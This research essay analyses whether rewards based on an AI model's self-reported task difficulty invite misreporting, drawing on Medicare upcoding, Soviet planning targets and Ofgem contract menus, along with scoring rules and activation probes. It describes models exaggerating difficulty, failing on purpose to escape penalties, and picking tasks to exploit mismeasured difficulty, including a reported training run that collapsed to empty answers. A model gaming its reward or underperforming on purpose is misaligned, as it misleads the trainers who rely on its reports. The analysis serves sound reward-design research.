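Private insurers' enrollees could have higher scores than people in traditional Medicare simply because they are sicker. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, addressed this by measuring how a county's average score changed as more of its residents joined private plans. When healthy people switch programmes, each programme's average score changes while the county's stays the same. But if private insurers raise the score of everyone who joins by 6 percent, the county's average rises by 0.6 percent when a tenth of its residents switch.

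They found that private enrollees' scores were 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, and that the difference was greater where insurers and doctors' practices were more closely integrated. The estimate is valid only if residents' health did not worsen for some other reason while private enrolment grew. According to MedPAC's summary, enrollees' scores rose about 6 percent faster in the first year after they joined a private plan and about 2 percent faster in the second.

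Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) studies a change in the prices Medicare pays hospitals. Medicare pays a set price per admission for each diagnosis group, and many groups came in pairs, with a higher price for patients with complications. Until 1988, patients aged 70 or over went into the higher-priced group automatically. When Medicare dropped the age rule, it recalculated the prices, and the gap between the two prices changed more in some pairs than in others. The reform caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions.

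Hospitals responded mainly by assigning more patients to the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did this more than others. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively. In a 2003 working-paper version, she estimated the extra payments at \$330 million to \$425 million a year. The finding matters for any reward that depends partly on self-reports, because the hospitals mostly changed their records rather than their work.

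### Birth weights and surgeons' report cards

Upcoding can occur even when payment depends on a measurement, which involves less judgement than a diagnosis. Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein studied such a case in *What Explains DRG Upcoding in Neonatology?* (2015). Since 2003, German hospitals have received more money for newborns whose birth weight falls below certain thresholds, so a baby of 1,490 grams brings in more than a baby of 1,510. After the change, suspiciously many recorded weights fell just below the thresholds. Jürges and Köberlein estimated that hospitals had shifted at least 12,000 premature babies into a lower weight class by 2010 and gained more than €100 million. The shifting was more common at thresholds where the difference in payment was larger.

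Among babies of similar weight, staff were also more likely to lower the recorded weight of those who would probably need expensive treatment. The false weights therefore contained some true information about cost that the payment formula had left out. Similarly, if a model overstated difficulty more on its harder tasks, its ratings would still rank the tasks usefully, even though each number would be wrong.

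Hospitals can respond this way even when payment isn't at stake. New York's published death rates for bypass surgery affected surgeons' reputations, and the state adjusted those rates using risk factors that hospitals reported. If 3 of a surgeon's 100 patients die when the recorded risk factors predict 2.5 deaths, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.2 and the surgeon looks worse than average. If the hospital records more risk factors and the prediction rises to 3, the ratio drops to 1 even though no more patients survive.

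In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found that the reported frequency of several risk factors rose sharply after the programme began, with the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease more than doubling. They attributed a substantial part of the state's apparent improvement to such changes. More complete recording could explain some of the rise, since hospitals had less reason to note every risk factor before the results were public. Evidence from health care often cannot be used to separate upcoding from more complete recording, because the only records of the patients' condition came from people whose scores depended on it.

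### How far the comparison extends to AI

Insurers and hospitals have information about their patients that the government lacks, and their reports change what they earn. A language model that reports how difficult a task is for it would be in the same position if it had information its trainer lacked. That is less clear, because an insurer can consult the medical record, whereas the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely predict which software tasks they would solve. Health care is therefore better evidence of the risk of tying rewards to self-reports than of the benefit. Misreporting also takes less effort for a model than for an insurer, which has to pay people to search charts or visit patients.

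Fuller recording has a close counterpart in AI. Overconfident models understate difficulty at first, much as traditional Medicare's records omit real conditions. Suppose a trainer sets benchmarks from the model's success rate at each stated difficulty. If the model later learns to report accurately, the old benchmarks will be too generous, and its reward will rise even though its reports have become more honest. The trainer would have to recalculate the benchmarks whenever the model's reporting changes.

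Favourable selection also has a counterpart in AI training. Johnson notes that errors in individual risk scores are expected, and matter only if they don't balance out across an insurer's enrollees. They don't balance out if the people who enrol are disproportionately those whose costs the formula overestimates. Similarly, a model that can choose its tasks may learn to prefer those whose difficulty it overrates, even if it reports its assessments honestly. In the 2026 figures, selection costs more than twice as much as coding, so stopping false reports would leave the larger problem in place. The comparison with AI training is loose here, because selection in Medicare Advantage depends partly on patients' choices.

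AI trainers have a great advantage because they can run the same model on the same task again. They can also directly compare two copies of a model trained under different rewards. Geruso and Layton needed county averages because a patient can't spend the same year in both traditional Medicare and a private plan. The trainers' advantage shrinks for long jobs in live systems, which are hard to repeat.

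A researcher can also examine a model's internal activations. The closest thing an insurer has is data collected for another purpose, such as the laboratory results and prescriptions that did not match the extra diagnoses. Those data were informative partly because they did not determine payment. The German birth weights show what can happen to a measurement once it does, although the staff recorded those weights themselves, and a model does not record its own activations.

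Insurers face legal risks that a model does not. Their executives must sign a statement that the diagnoses they submit are accurate, and CMS can audit the records and reclaim money. Training can include a penalty for misstatement, but the penalty is just another term in the reward and works only when the trainer detects the misstatement. Upcoding grew in Medicare Advantage despite the legal risks, so there is reason to expect more misstatement from a model that doesn't face them. However, insurers have specialist staff and years to study the payment rules, while a model early in training may have found very few of the profitable misstatements.

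Finally, insurers decide to pursue diagnoses, while training can change a model's reports without any decision to deceive. But even in health care, upcoding can spread without further decisions. Johnson compares two insurers with the same kind of enrollees. One has an average risk score of 1.035 and receives \$88 a month per person to spend on extra benefits. The other codes more intensively, has an average score of 1.085 and receives \$120. If better benefits attract enrollees, the second insurer takes them from the first, and average coding intensity rises although neither insurer has changed how it codes. Reinforcement learning can similarly make higher stated difficulties more common among a model's responses.

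## Reward rules that make an honest assessment pay, and their limits

Medicare Advantage pays insurers more for sicker patients, but it does not pay them for describing patients accurately. A trainer can reward a model's accuracy directly by comparing its stated probability of success with whether it succeeds. Under some such rules, the model earns the most reward on average by stating the probability it believes. However, these rules cannot also give easy and hard tasks the same average reward while still rewarding success, unless the trainer has information that doesn't come from the model.

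### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true belief. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. As before, let $s$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $r$ be the stated difficulty. The model's stated probability of success is then $q=1-r$, and the trainer charges it $(q-s)^2$. If the true probability is $p$, the average charge is

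$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The model's statement affects only the second term, which is zero when $q=p$. On the easy task, where $p$ is 0.9, the average penalty is 0.09 for an honest statement and 0.34 for a statement of 0.4. The penalty is the same whether the model overstates or understates difficulty by a given amount, so the rule works against both an untrained model's overconfidence and later exaggeration.

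The trainer doesn't have to catch any particular false statement. A model that often calls easy tasks hard will pay more over many tasks.

On its own, however, the Brier score rewards failure. The term $p(1-p)$ is zero when success is impossible, so a model can avoid the penalty by failing on purpose and predicting that it will fail. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier score alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

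### RLCR

Damani and colleagues' main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), avoids this by also rewarding correct answers:

$$R=s-(q-s)^2.$$

They prove that, for any answer, the model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability that the answer is right. They also prove that, among answers with honest statements, the average reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. Both results follow from the average charge above. An honest model's average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model can't gain on average by deliberately answering wrongly.

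*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives another way to understand this reward. Suppose a system submits the model's answer only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold $t$. A submitted answer earns $1-t$ if it is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong, and a withheld answer earns 0. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives exactly the RLCR reward. An honest model with a higher chance of being right has its answer submitted at more thresholds and earns more, on average, at each.

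Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score charges $-\ln q$ after a success and $-\ln(1-q)$ after a failure, so the charge for a confident mistake has no upper limit. With a reward of 1 for success, an honest model averages

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

On the hard task, where $p$ is 0.4, this comes to about −0.27. A model that fails on purpose and states a probability of 0 gets exactly 0, so deliberate failure gives a higher reward. The same is true of any task where the model's chance of success is below about 0.65.

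Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let $S(q,s)$ be the charge and $\lambda$ the reward for success. An honest model never gains from a less likely answer if

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier score, the left side is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a success reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the left side grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite success reward is enough.

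Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic and Brier scores on a guessing game in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model can also abstain by giving an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score abstained on nearly every question, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4 percent. The logarithmic score did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 59.5 percent with the logarithmic score and 62.1 percent with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suspect that the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model.

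### What RLCR achieved in training

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and two sets of training questions. One set was a version of HotpotQA with 20,000 questions. For each question, the researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

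The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness alone. It also includes a separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| Test questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
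| | With separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| | With separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | With separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

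RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from the written discussion of uncertainty. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's calibration error rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that discussion, while the ordinary model's error was still 0.34 when they told it to include one.

The classifier did about as well as RLCR on the kinds of question it had trained on, and in mathematics it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. On familiar tasks, a trainer could therefore get much the same information from a predictor that is not rewarded for the answer. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions, although its calibration error there was still large, at 0.21.

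Results on other models were mixed. RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt with Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers describe these runs as lightly tuned and conclude only that calibration did not emerge easily.

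Damani and colleagues' theorem identifies the statements that earn the most reward, but training may not find them, because it can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this limit for stated confidence. Accuracy and calibration can also conflict during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that raises accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration. This is because reinforcing right answers also reinforces the high confidence that comes with them.

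Another option is to separate the two rewards. Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer questions and applied a calibration reward only to its discussion and stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent and calibration error was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on average but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

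The RLCR model states its confidence after answering, so its confidence is about that particular answer, not how difficult the task is at full effort. A trainer could score an estimate made before the work in the same way. But in these experiments, the model's statement affected its reward only through the score for accuracy. If an agent's stated difficulty also sets its benchmark, the agent has another incentive, which is to state whatever difficulty gives it an easier benchmark.

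### Scoring does not cancel a side payment

Suppose the trainer subtracts a benchmark based on the model's stated probability and also charges for inaccuracy. Let $k$ be the weight on the benchmark and $w$ the weight on the Brier score:

$$R=s-kq-w(s-q)^2.$$

With $k=1$ and $w=0$, this is the unscored reward $s-(1-r)$, under which exaggeration always pays. In general, the average reward is

$$p-kq-w\bigl[p(1-p)+(q-p)^2\bigr].$$

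Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $-k-2w(q-p)=0$, so the best statement is

$$q=p-\frac{k}{2w},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The model understates its chance of success by $k/(2w)$, and so overstates difficulty by the same amount.

When $k$ and $w$ are both 1, the shift is 0.5. The model's stated difficulty is then 0.6 for the easy task, whose true difficulty is 0.1, and 1 for the hard task, because a stated probability can't go below 0. When $w$ is 5, the shift falls to 0.1. Giving the score more weight shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because the squared penalty for a small misstatement is tiny, while the extra reward for stating a higher difficulty grows in direct proportion to the misstatement.

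A trainer who knows $k$ and $w$ could add the shift back to recover the true probability, but only if the stated probability is strictly between 0 and 1. With both weights at 1, the model states a probability of 0 for every task it would fail more than half the time, so the trainer can't tell those tasks apart.

Raising $w$ also makes failure more attractive. With $k=1$ and $w=5$, the best statements earn averages of −0.40 on the easy task and −1.15 on the hard one, while failing on purpose and stating a probability of 0 earns 0. To prevent this, the trainer must make the success reward at least as large as $w$. If both are 5, the averages become 3.2 and 0.45. The difference between the tasks is then 2.75, compared with 2.5 for a success reward of 5 with no benchmark and no score. The adjustment was meant to make the hard task relatively more attractive, but it makes it relatively less attractive.

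### Why no such rule can equalise easy and hard tasks

This failure is not specific to the Brier score. Take any reward that depends only on the stated probability and on whether the model succeeds. Let $a(q)$ be the reward for a success after stating $q$, and $b(q)$ the reward for a failure. On a task with true probability $p$, the average is

$$p\,a(q)+(1-p)\,b(q).$$

For a fixed statement, this is a straight line in $p$. If honesty is optimal, the honest model is always on the highest of these lines, so its average reward is

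$$V(p)=\max_q\,\bigl[p\,a(q)+(1-p)\,b(q)\bigr].$$

The maximum of a set of straight lines is a convex function, so its slope never decreases as $p$ rises. The slope at $p$ is $a(p)-b(p)$, the extra reward for succeeding rather than failing.

If that slope is zero, the model earns the same whether it succeeds or fails, so it gains nothing by trying. If the slope is negative, it gains by failing. The model therefore gains from trying on every task only if $V$ rises with $p$, which means that harder tasks earn less. Full equalisation would require a flat $V$, which would make the rewards for success and failure equal.

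Convexity also sets a minimum for the difference between two tasks. Between $p=0.4$ and $p=0.9$, the slope is never less than it is at 0.4, so

$$V(0.9)-V(0.4)\ \ge\ 0.5\,\bigl[a(0.4)-b(0.4)\bigr].$$

For success on the hard task to earn at least one point more than failure, the easy task must earn at least half a point more than the hard one. Rewarding the raw result already achieves this minimum gap without asking the model anything.

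| Reward | Average on easy task | Average on hard task | Difference | Extra reward for success on hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| RLCR, honest statements | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Result minus the true probability, known from outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

RLCR makes statements honest but widens the gap between the tasks, because its average reward is $p^2$. It also gives the weakest incentive to improve on the hardest tasks. Raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the average raw result but only 0.0075 to the average RLCR reward. The last rule in the table avoids the limit because its benchmark doesn't depend on what the model states, so it needs a source of information other than the model's report.

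The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The trainer applies the same rule to both tasks and rewards nothing except the statement and a pass or fail.
- The model maximises its average reward, and $p$ is the probability implied by its own information.
- It can state any probability without changing its work.
- It can lower its chance of success if that pays.

The same minimum applies even if the model does best by misstating difficulty, because it is still choosing the highest line and its average reward is still convex. The third assumption fails for a system such as AdaCtrl, where the model's difficulty tag changes how long it reasons.

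The gap between 0.81 and 0.16, like any difference between tasks, matters mainly when the agent can choose its tasks. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the trainer assigned the questions.

### Targets that enterprises set for themselves

The same problem arose in Soviet planning. A factory manager on an ordinary piecework bonus gains by persuading planners that output will be low, because a low target is easier to beat. In 1971 the Soviet government began introducing a bonus that also depended on how ambitious a target the enterprise chose. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses the incentives this bonus created.

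The planners first assign a tentative target $\bar y$ and a bonus $\bar B$ for meeting it. The enterprise then picks its own target $\hat y$, which changes the planned bonus to

$$\hat B=\bar B+\beta(\hat y-\bar y).$$

After it produces $y$, it receives

$$B=\begin{cases}\hat B+\alpha(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y\ge\hat y,\\ \hat B-\gamma(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y<\hat y,\end{cases}\qquad 0<\alpha<\beta<\gamma.$$

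The enterprise earns $\beta$ for each unit it promised in advance. It earns a smaller amount, $\alpha$, for each unit beyond its promise and loses a larger amount, $\gamma$, for each unit it falls short. Soviet guidance set $\alpha$ at least 30 percent below $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at least 30 percent above it.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1.3, with a tentative target of 100 and a bonus of 50. An enterprise that knows it can produce 120 earns 70 by choosing a target of 120. A target of 100 would earn it 64, and so would a target of 140. If the enterprise is uncertain about its output, Weitzman shows that its best target is one it will meet with probability

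$$\frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}.$$

With these numbers, this is one half, so the enterprise reports its median forecast. An enterprise that dislikes risk would choose a lower target.

An enterprise with worse conditions still earns less. One that can produce only 80 does best by saying so, but its bonus is 30. In fact, when the two margins are equal, the formula reduces to

$$B=\bar B+\beta(y-\bar y)-(\gamma-\beta)\,|y-\hat y|.$$

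This scheme pays ordinary piecework rates against a fixed benchmark, minus a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, just as RLCR uses the raw result minus a penalty. The enterprise's own target affects only the penalty. To pay both enterprises 50, the planners would have to know enough to give the first a tentative target of 120 and the second a tentative target of 80.

The same happens if a trainer applies the formula to batches of 100 tasks, with a tentative target of 65 successes and a tentative bonus of 0. A model that states accurate targets averages about +24 on a batch of easy tasks and −26 on a batch of hard ones, almost the same as under a common benchmark. The formula isn't suited to single tasks graded pass or fail, because with the same coefficients a model earns the most by predicting certain success whenever its chance of success exceeds one half and certain failure otherwise.

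Planners could try to correct tentative targets by looking at past output, but this tempts enterprises to hold back output to keep later targets low. Weitzman calls this the dynamic incentive problem. He says the reform reduced it by fixing targets for five years but did not remove it. He found the scheme clever but said its merits in practice remained to be seen.

Companies have a similar problem with salespeople, who know their markets but may understate expected sales to get an easier quota. In 1978 Gonik proposed and implemented a bonus that depended on both a salesperson's forecast and actual sales. Like the Soviet bonus, it was piecewise linear, meaning the pay rate changed at set points. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (2005) compared Gonik's scheme with a menu of simpler contracts, each with a constant pay rate. According to *Compensation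 Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand*, the menu performed better.

The latter paper also identifies an exception to the limit. Because sales can take many values, two kinds of salesperson may differ in the spread of their likely sales as well as in the average. If they do, the firm can sometimes get both kinds to report truthfully and work hard while paying neither more than the minimum that keeps them in the job. A single pass-or-fail result carries too little information for this. Even with richer results, the firm must know which forecasts each kind might have, and pay may have to fall at some points as sales rise.

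### Menus of contracts

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the theory of contract menus for regulated companies, which know their costs better than the regulator does. The regulator offers several contracts, and a company's choice reveals information about its costs. For this to work, according to *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026), each type of agent must get at least as much from its own contract as from the one meant for another type.

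RLCR also offers the model a menu of rewards. Its reward can be rewritten as $2qs-q^2$, so a model that states a success probability of $q$ loses $q^2$ whatever the outcome and gains $2q$ if it succeeds. Stating a higher $q$ increases both amounts, so it benefits only a model that is likely to succeed.

An example with two contracts shows why agents with easy cases receive extra pay. Suppose the contract for hard tasks pays $m(s-0.4)$, which averages 0 on a hard task. An agent with an easy task, where $s$ averages 0.9, could choose that contract and average $0.5m$. To keep that agent honest, the contract for easy tasks must pay at least as much on average, for example $s-0.9+0.5m$.

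If $m$ is 1, the extra reward is 0.5, the same as the gap in the raw results. If $m$ is 0.4, the extra reward falls to 0.2, but success on the hard task is then rewarded only 0.4 more than failure. A menu can therefore narrow the gap by weakening the incentive on hard tasks. This may be a poor trade if the reward also includes a penalty for length or time, because the penalty the model avoids by giving up early might then exceed the reward it would gain by succeeding.

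For a regulator, the extra pay is money that consumers lose. A trainer loses nothing by giving more reward, so only the difference in reward between tasks matters, because it affects which task an agent chooses.

### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used such a menu, called the Information Quality Incentive, for the companies that run gas and electricity networks. Each company forecast its spending, and the ratio of that forecast to Ofgem's own baseline determined its contract. A company with a low forecast kept a larger share of any saving, while one with a high forecast got a larger allowance but a smaller share and less additional income.

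Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, includes the full menu for transmission companies. The table shows part of that menu, with Ofgem's baseline set to 100.

| Actual spending | Reward if the forecast was 100 | Reward if the forecast was 120 | Reward if the forecast was 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | **−7.00** | −7.50 |
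| 140 | −17.50 | −16.00 | **−15.50** |

In every row, the accurate forecast pays best. But the reward for an accurate forecast falls from 2.50 to −15.50 down the diagonal as costs rise. A company whose network really was more expensive than Ofgem believed would lose money by saying so, though it would lose more by hiding it. Only a better baseline could prevent an honest company from taking that loss.

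By 2018, the price controls known as RIIO-1 were more than half over in three sectors, and Ofgem found that companies' forecasts had been systematically higher than the costs then expected by the end of the controls. It said that some of the difference might come from savings, but that companies might also have inflated their forecasts. It therefore reassessed the menu and fast-tracking, a procedure that approved good business plans early. Utility Week, a trade magazine, reports that companies with fast-tracked plans could also keep a larger share of their savings.

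The menu gave companies little incentive to forecast accurately once their forecasts were close to their true costs. A company with costs of 100 lost 0.03 by forecasting 105. Ofgem's slides give a similar example from gas distribution, where a company that spent £85 million lost £0.3 million because it had forecast £105 million. One option was a steeper menu, which would have raised this loss to £2 million. A trainer might similarly raise the weight on a Brier score.

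Ofgem was also concerned that a company's forecast might influence the menu itself. If a higher forecast raised the baseline from 100 to only 100.1, a company with costs of 100 would gain about 0.05, more than the 0.03 it would lose by exaggerating. That gain is a side payment of the kind derived above, and it would make exaggeration profitable even though the published table favours accuracy. The slides don't establish that this is why the forecasts were too high.

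Ofgem also looked for ways to rely less on company forecasts. One option would have let a company keep more of its savings if Ofgem could estimate a large share of its costs independently. For example, a company would keep 50 percent of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate and none on the rest. If Ofgem could estimate 60 percent of the costs, the company's overall share of savings would be 30 percent.

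Ofgem later moved away from the menu. *RIIO-ED2 framework decision* (2020), by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes Ofgem's proposal for electricity distribution, which combined "confidence-dependent" incentive rates with a separate reward for good business plans. Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025) still includes that reward, with assessments of minimum requirements, costs and quality. Ofgem and the companies still disagree about costs. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies requested, compared with 84 percent in the previous round. Those cuts don't show how much the companies exaggerated, because Ofgem's own estimates may be wrong.

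### Contracts when the chance of success is private

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a model closer to an AI agent's situation. A principal wants to assign one task to one of several agents. Each agent privately knows its probability of success and its cost of effort. The principal asks for both, picks an agent and promises a payment for success. The chosen agent then decides whether to make the effort, and the principal can't see whether it did.

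In this model, an agent's incentives depend only on the ratio of its cost to its probability of success, which is the smallest success payment that makes the effort worthwhile. If effort costs 0.18, an agent with a 0.9 chance of success needs a payment of 0.2, while one with a 0.4 chance needs 0.45. A principal who offers 0.45 so that either agent would make the effort leaves the first with an average surplus of 0.225 and the second with none. The easy case therefore again earns extra pay, even though the model rules out fixed charges and penalties for failure.

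Reports also affect who gets the work. Bollini and colleagues prove that under any rule that keeps agents honest, reporting a higher ratio cannot improve an agent's chance of getting the task. In their optimal rule, the principal also considers each agent's chance of success, since two agents with the same ratio may be worth different amounts to her.

Agents' private information can greatly reduce the principal's profit. With $N$ agents and $K$ possible types for each, she can always earn at least $1/(NK)$ of what she would earn if she knew the types but still had to motivate effort. This guarantee is a quarter for two agents with two types each. In the worst case, she can't beat the $1/(NK)$ guarantee by more than a constant factor. With several tasks, there may be no best rule. In one example with two agents and two tasks, the principal can always increase her profit a little by making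 certain assignments rarer and raising the payment for success on them.

However, the principal doesn't always earn less when the agent's findings are private. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) considers an agent that may privately discover something that bears on whether a project will succeed. An AI agent might, for example, find evidence partway through a job that a program can be repaired. If both the discovery and success are possible only when the project is viable, the principal earns as much as she would if she could write the discovery into the contract. Some of the best contracts in this case don't require the agent to report anything. But the result concerns how much the principal earns, and it doesn't make viable and hopeless projects equally rewarding for the agent.

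## Reading difficulty from a model's internal states

If a model's activations show how likely it is to succeed, a trainer could adjust the reward without relying on the model's own report. This might also avoid the limit on scoring rules, which applies when the adjustment depends only on that report and whether the model succeeds.

For this to work, the internal signal must track how difficult the task is for this particular model, and it must stay valid as training changes the model. The model must also not be able to change the signal easily.

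### How a probe works

As a language model processes a task, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is often thousands of numbers long. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on tasks of known difficulty and records the activations at one layer and one token. The token is usually at the end of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole task but hasn't started its answer.

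Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, use the standard linear form:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The researcher chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average squared gap between the prediction $\hat y$ and the known difficulty. The language model doesn't change. For a new task, the trainer runs the prompt through the model and puts the activations into the formula.

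Suppose a model had only two activations, and the trained probe had weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and a constant of 0.1. A task that produces activations of 2 and 1 gets a reading of 0.6, and one that produces 0.5 and −1 gets 0.1.

Researchers often test a probe by its rank correlation on tasks it was not trained on. A correlation of 1 means the probe puts the tasks in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the true one. As with stated probabilities, a probe can rank tasks well and still give inaccurate readings, so a trainer who wants to use it as a benchmark also has to check those readings against actual success rates.

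A probe learns to predict whatever its labels measure, which might be people's results, other models' results or the model's own results. Only the model's own results measure the kind of difficulty that a reward adjustment needs. Using them as labels doesn't require repeated attempts at the same task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes to predict whether a model's single most likely answer to a mathematics problem would be right, and reached an AUROC of 0.84 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A probe could therefore help with jobs that nobody can repeat, provided the trainer has results from many similar jobs.

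### Human difficulty is easier to read than the model's own

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 open models in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. The problems came from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition; Codeforces, a programming contest site; and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The difficulty labels were based on people's results for the first two and on the results of language models on a public leaderboard for GSM8K.

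The best probes reached a correlation of 0.88 on the AMC problems and 0.81 on Codeforces, but only 0.58 on GSM8K. Every model's best probe did better on the AMC than on GSM8K, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 on the AMC and 0.37 to 0.58 on GSM8K. Probes on larger models tended to predict human difficulty better, but size made less difference on GSM8K.

This comparison is uncertain because the problems differ as well as the labels. GSM8K's problems are all fairly easy, so a probe may have less variation to detect. Its labels also describe other models, so they are only a rough guide to what the probed model finds difficult.

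*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, avoids both issues. It uses the same AMC problems for both kinds of label, and measures model difficulty by the pass rate of the model whose activations the probe reads. The table gives the rank correlations, with the last column for a predictor that uses only which words the problem contains.

| Model | Probe for human difficulty | Probe for the model's own success rate | Own success rate predicted from words alone |
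|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The activations contain information about the model's own chance of solving a problem that the problem's wording alone does not. But difficulty for humans is much easier to predict from the activations, and the gap widens as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer. Predictions of the model's own success become less accurate, and part of this decline may come from the labels. The researchers estimated this model's success rates from only five attempts per problem, and when a model solves more problems, there are fewer differences in success rate to rank. Predictions based on wording also became less accurate, as one would expect if the labels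 had become harder to predict by any method.

The distinction matters because a trainer could easily choose the wrong probe. Suppose few students solve a problem, but the model solves it nine times in ten. A probe for human difficulty might read 0.6 when the model's own difficulty is 0.1. With a benchmark of 0.4, the model would average +0.5 on the problem, the same unearned reward it would get by overstating the difficulty. An agent that could choose its tasks would learn to look for problems that are hard for people but easy for it.

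Although the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's own success gave the weaker signal, it predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did at every level of reasoning. The length of the model's answers was a poor guide, because it wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

The probes were also accurate enough to use for choosing between models. By sending each MATH problem to a model likely to solve it cheaply, the researchers matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70 percent lower cost. The experiment did not use the readings to reward any model, so it created no pressure for the readings to change.

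### Keeping a probe valid during training

A task's difficulty for a model changes as the model learns. Suppose training raises the model's chance of success on the hard task from 0.4 to 0.7, but an old probe still gives a difficulty of 0.6. The adjusted reward for attempting the task then averages +0.3, and an agent that chooses its tasks will favour this one even though it has already learned to do it.

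Lugoloobi and Russell compared two kinds of probe over the course of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 mathematics problems, saved a copy of the model at every step and fitted new probes to each copy. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7 percent to a peak of 76.2 percent. Probes for human difficulty on the AMC problems stayed stable or improved, but probes for the GSM8K labels became less accurate across most early and middle layers, by half in some places.

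After allowing for the general trend over training, copies of the model with a stronger human-difficulty probe tended to be more accurate, while those with a stronger GSM8K probe tended to be slightly less accurate. All these copies came from a single training run, so these patterns might not hold in another.

Each copy had a freshly fitted probe, so an outdated probe can't explain the decline. The GSM8K labels had become harder to predict from the activations with a linear formula. But those labels are fixed and describe other models, so they would be expected to match a model less and less as it improves. The decline therefore doesn't show that a model's internal representation of its own difficulty fades in training. Still, the result shows that a trainer who simply chose the most accurate and stable probe would end up measuring human difficulty.

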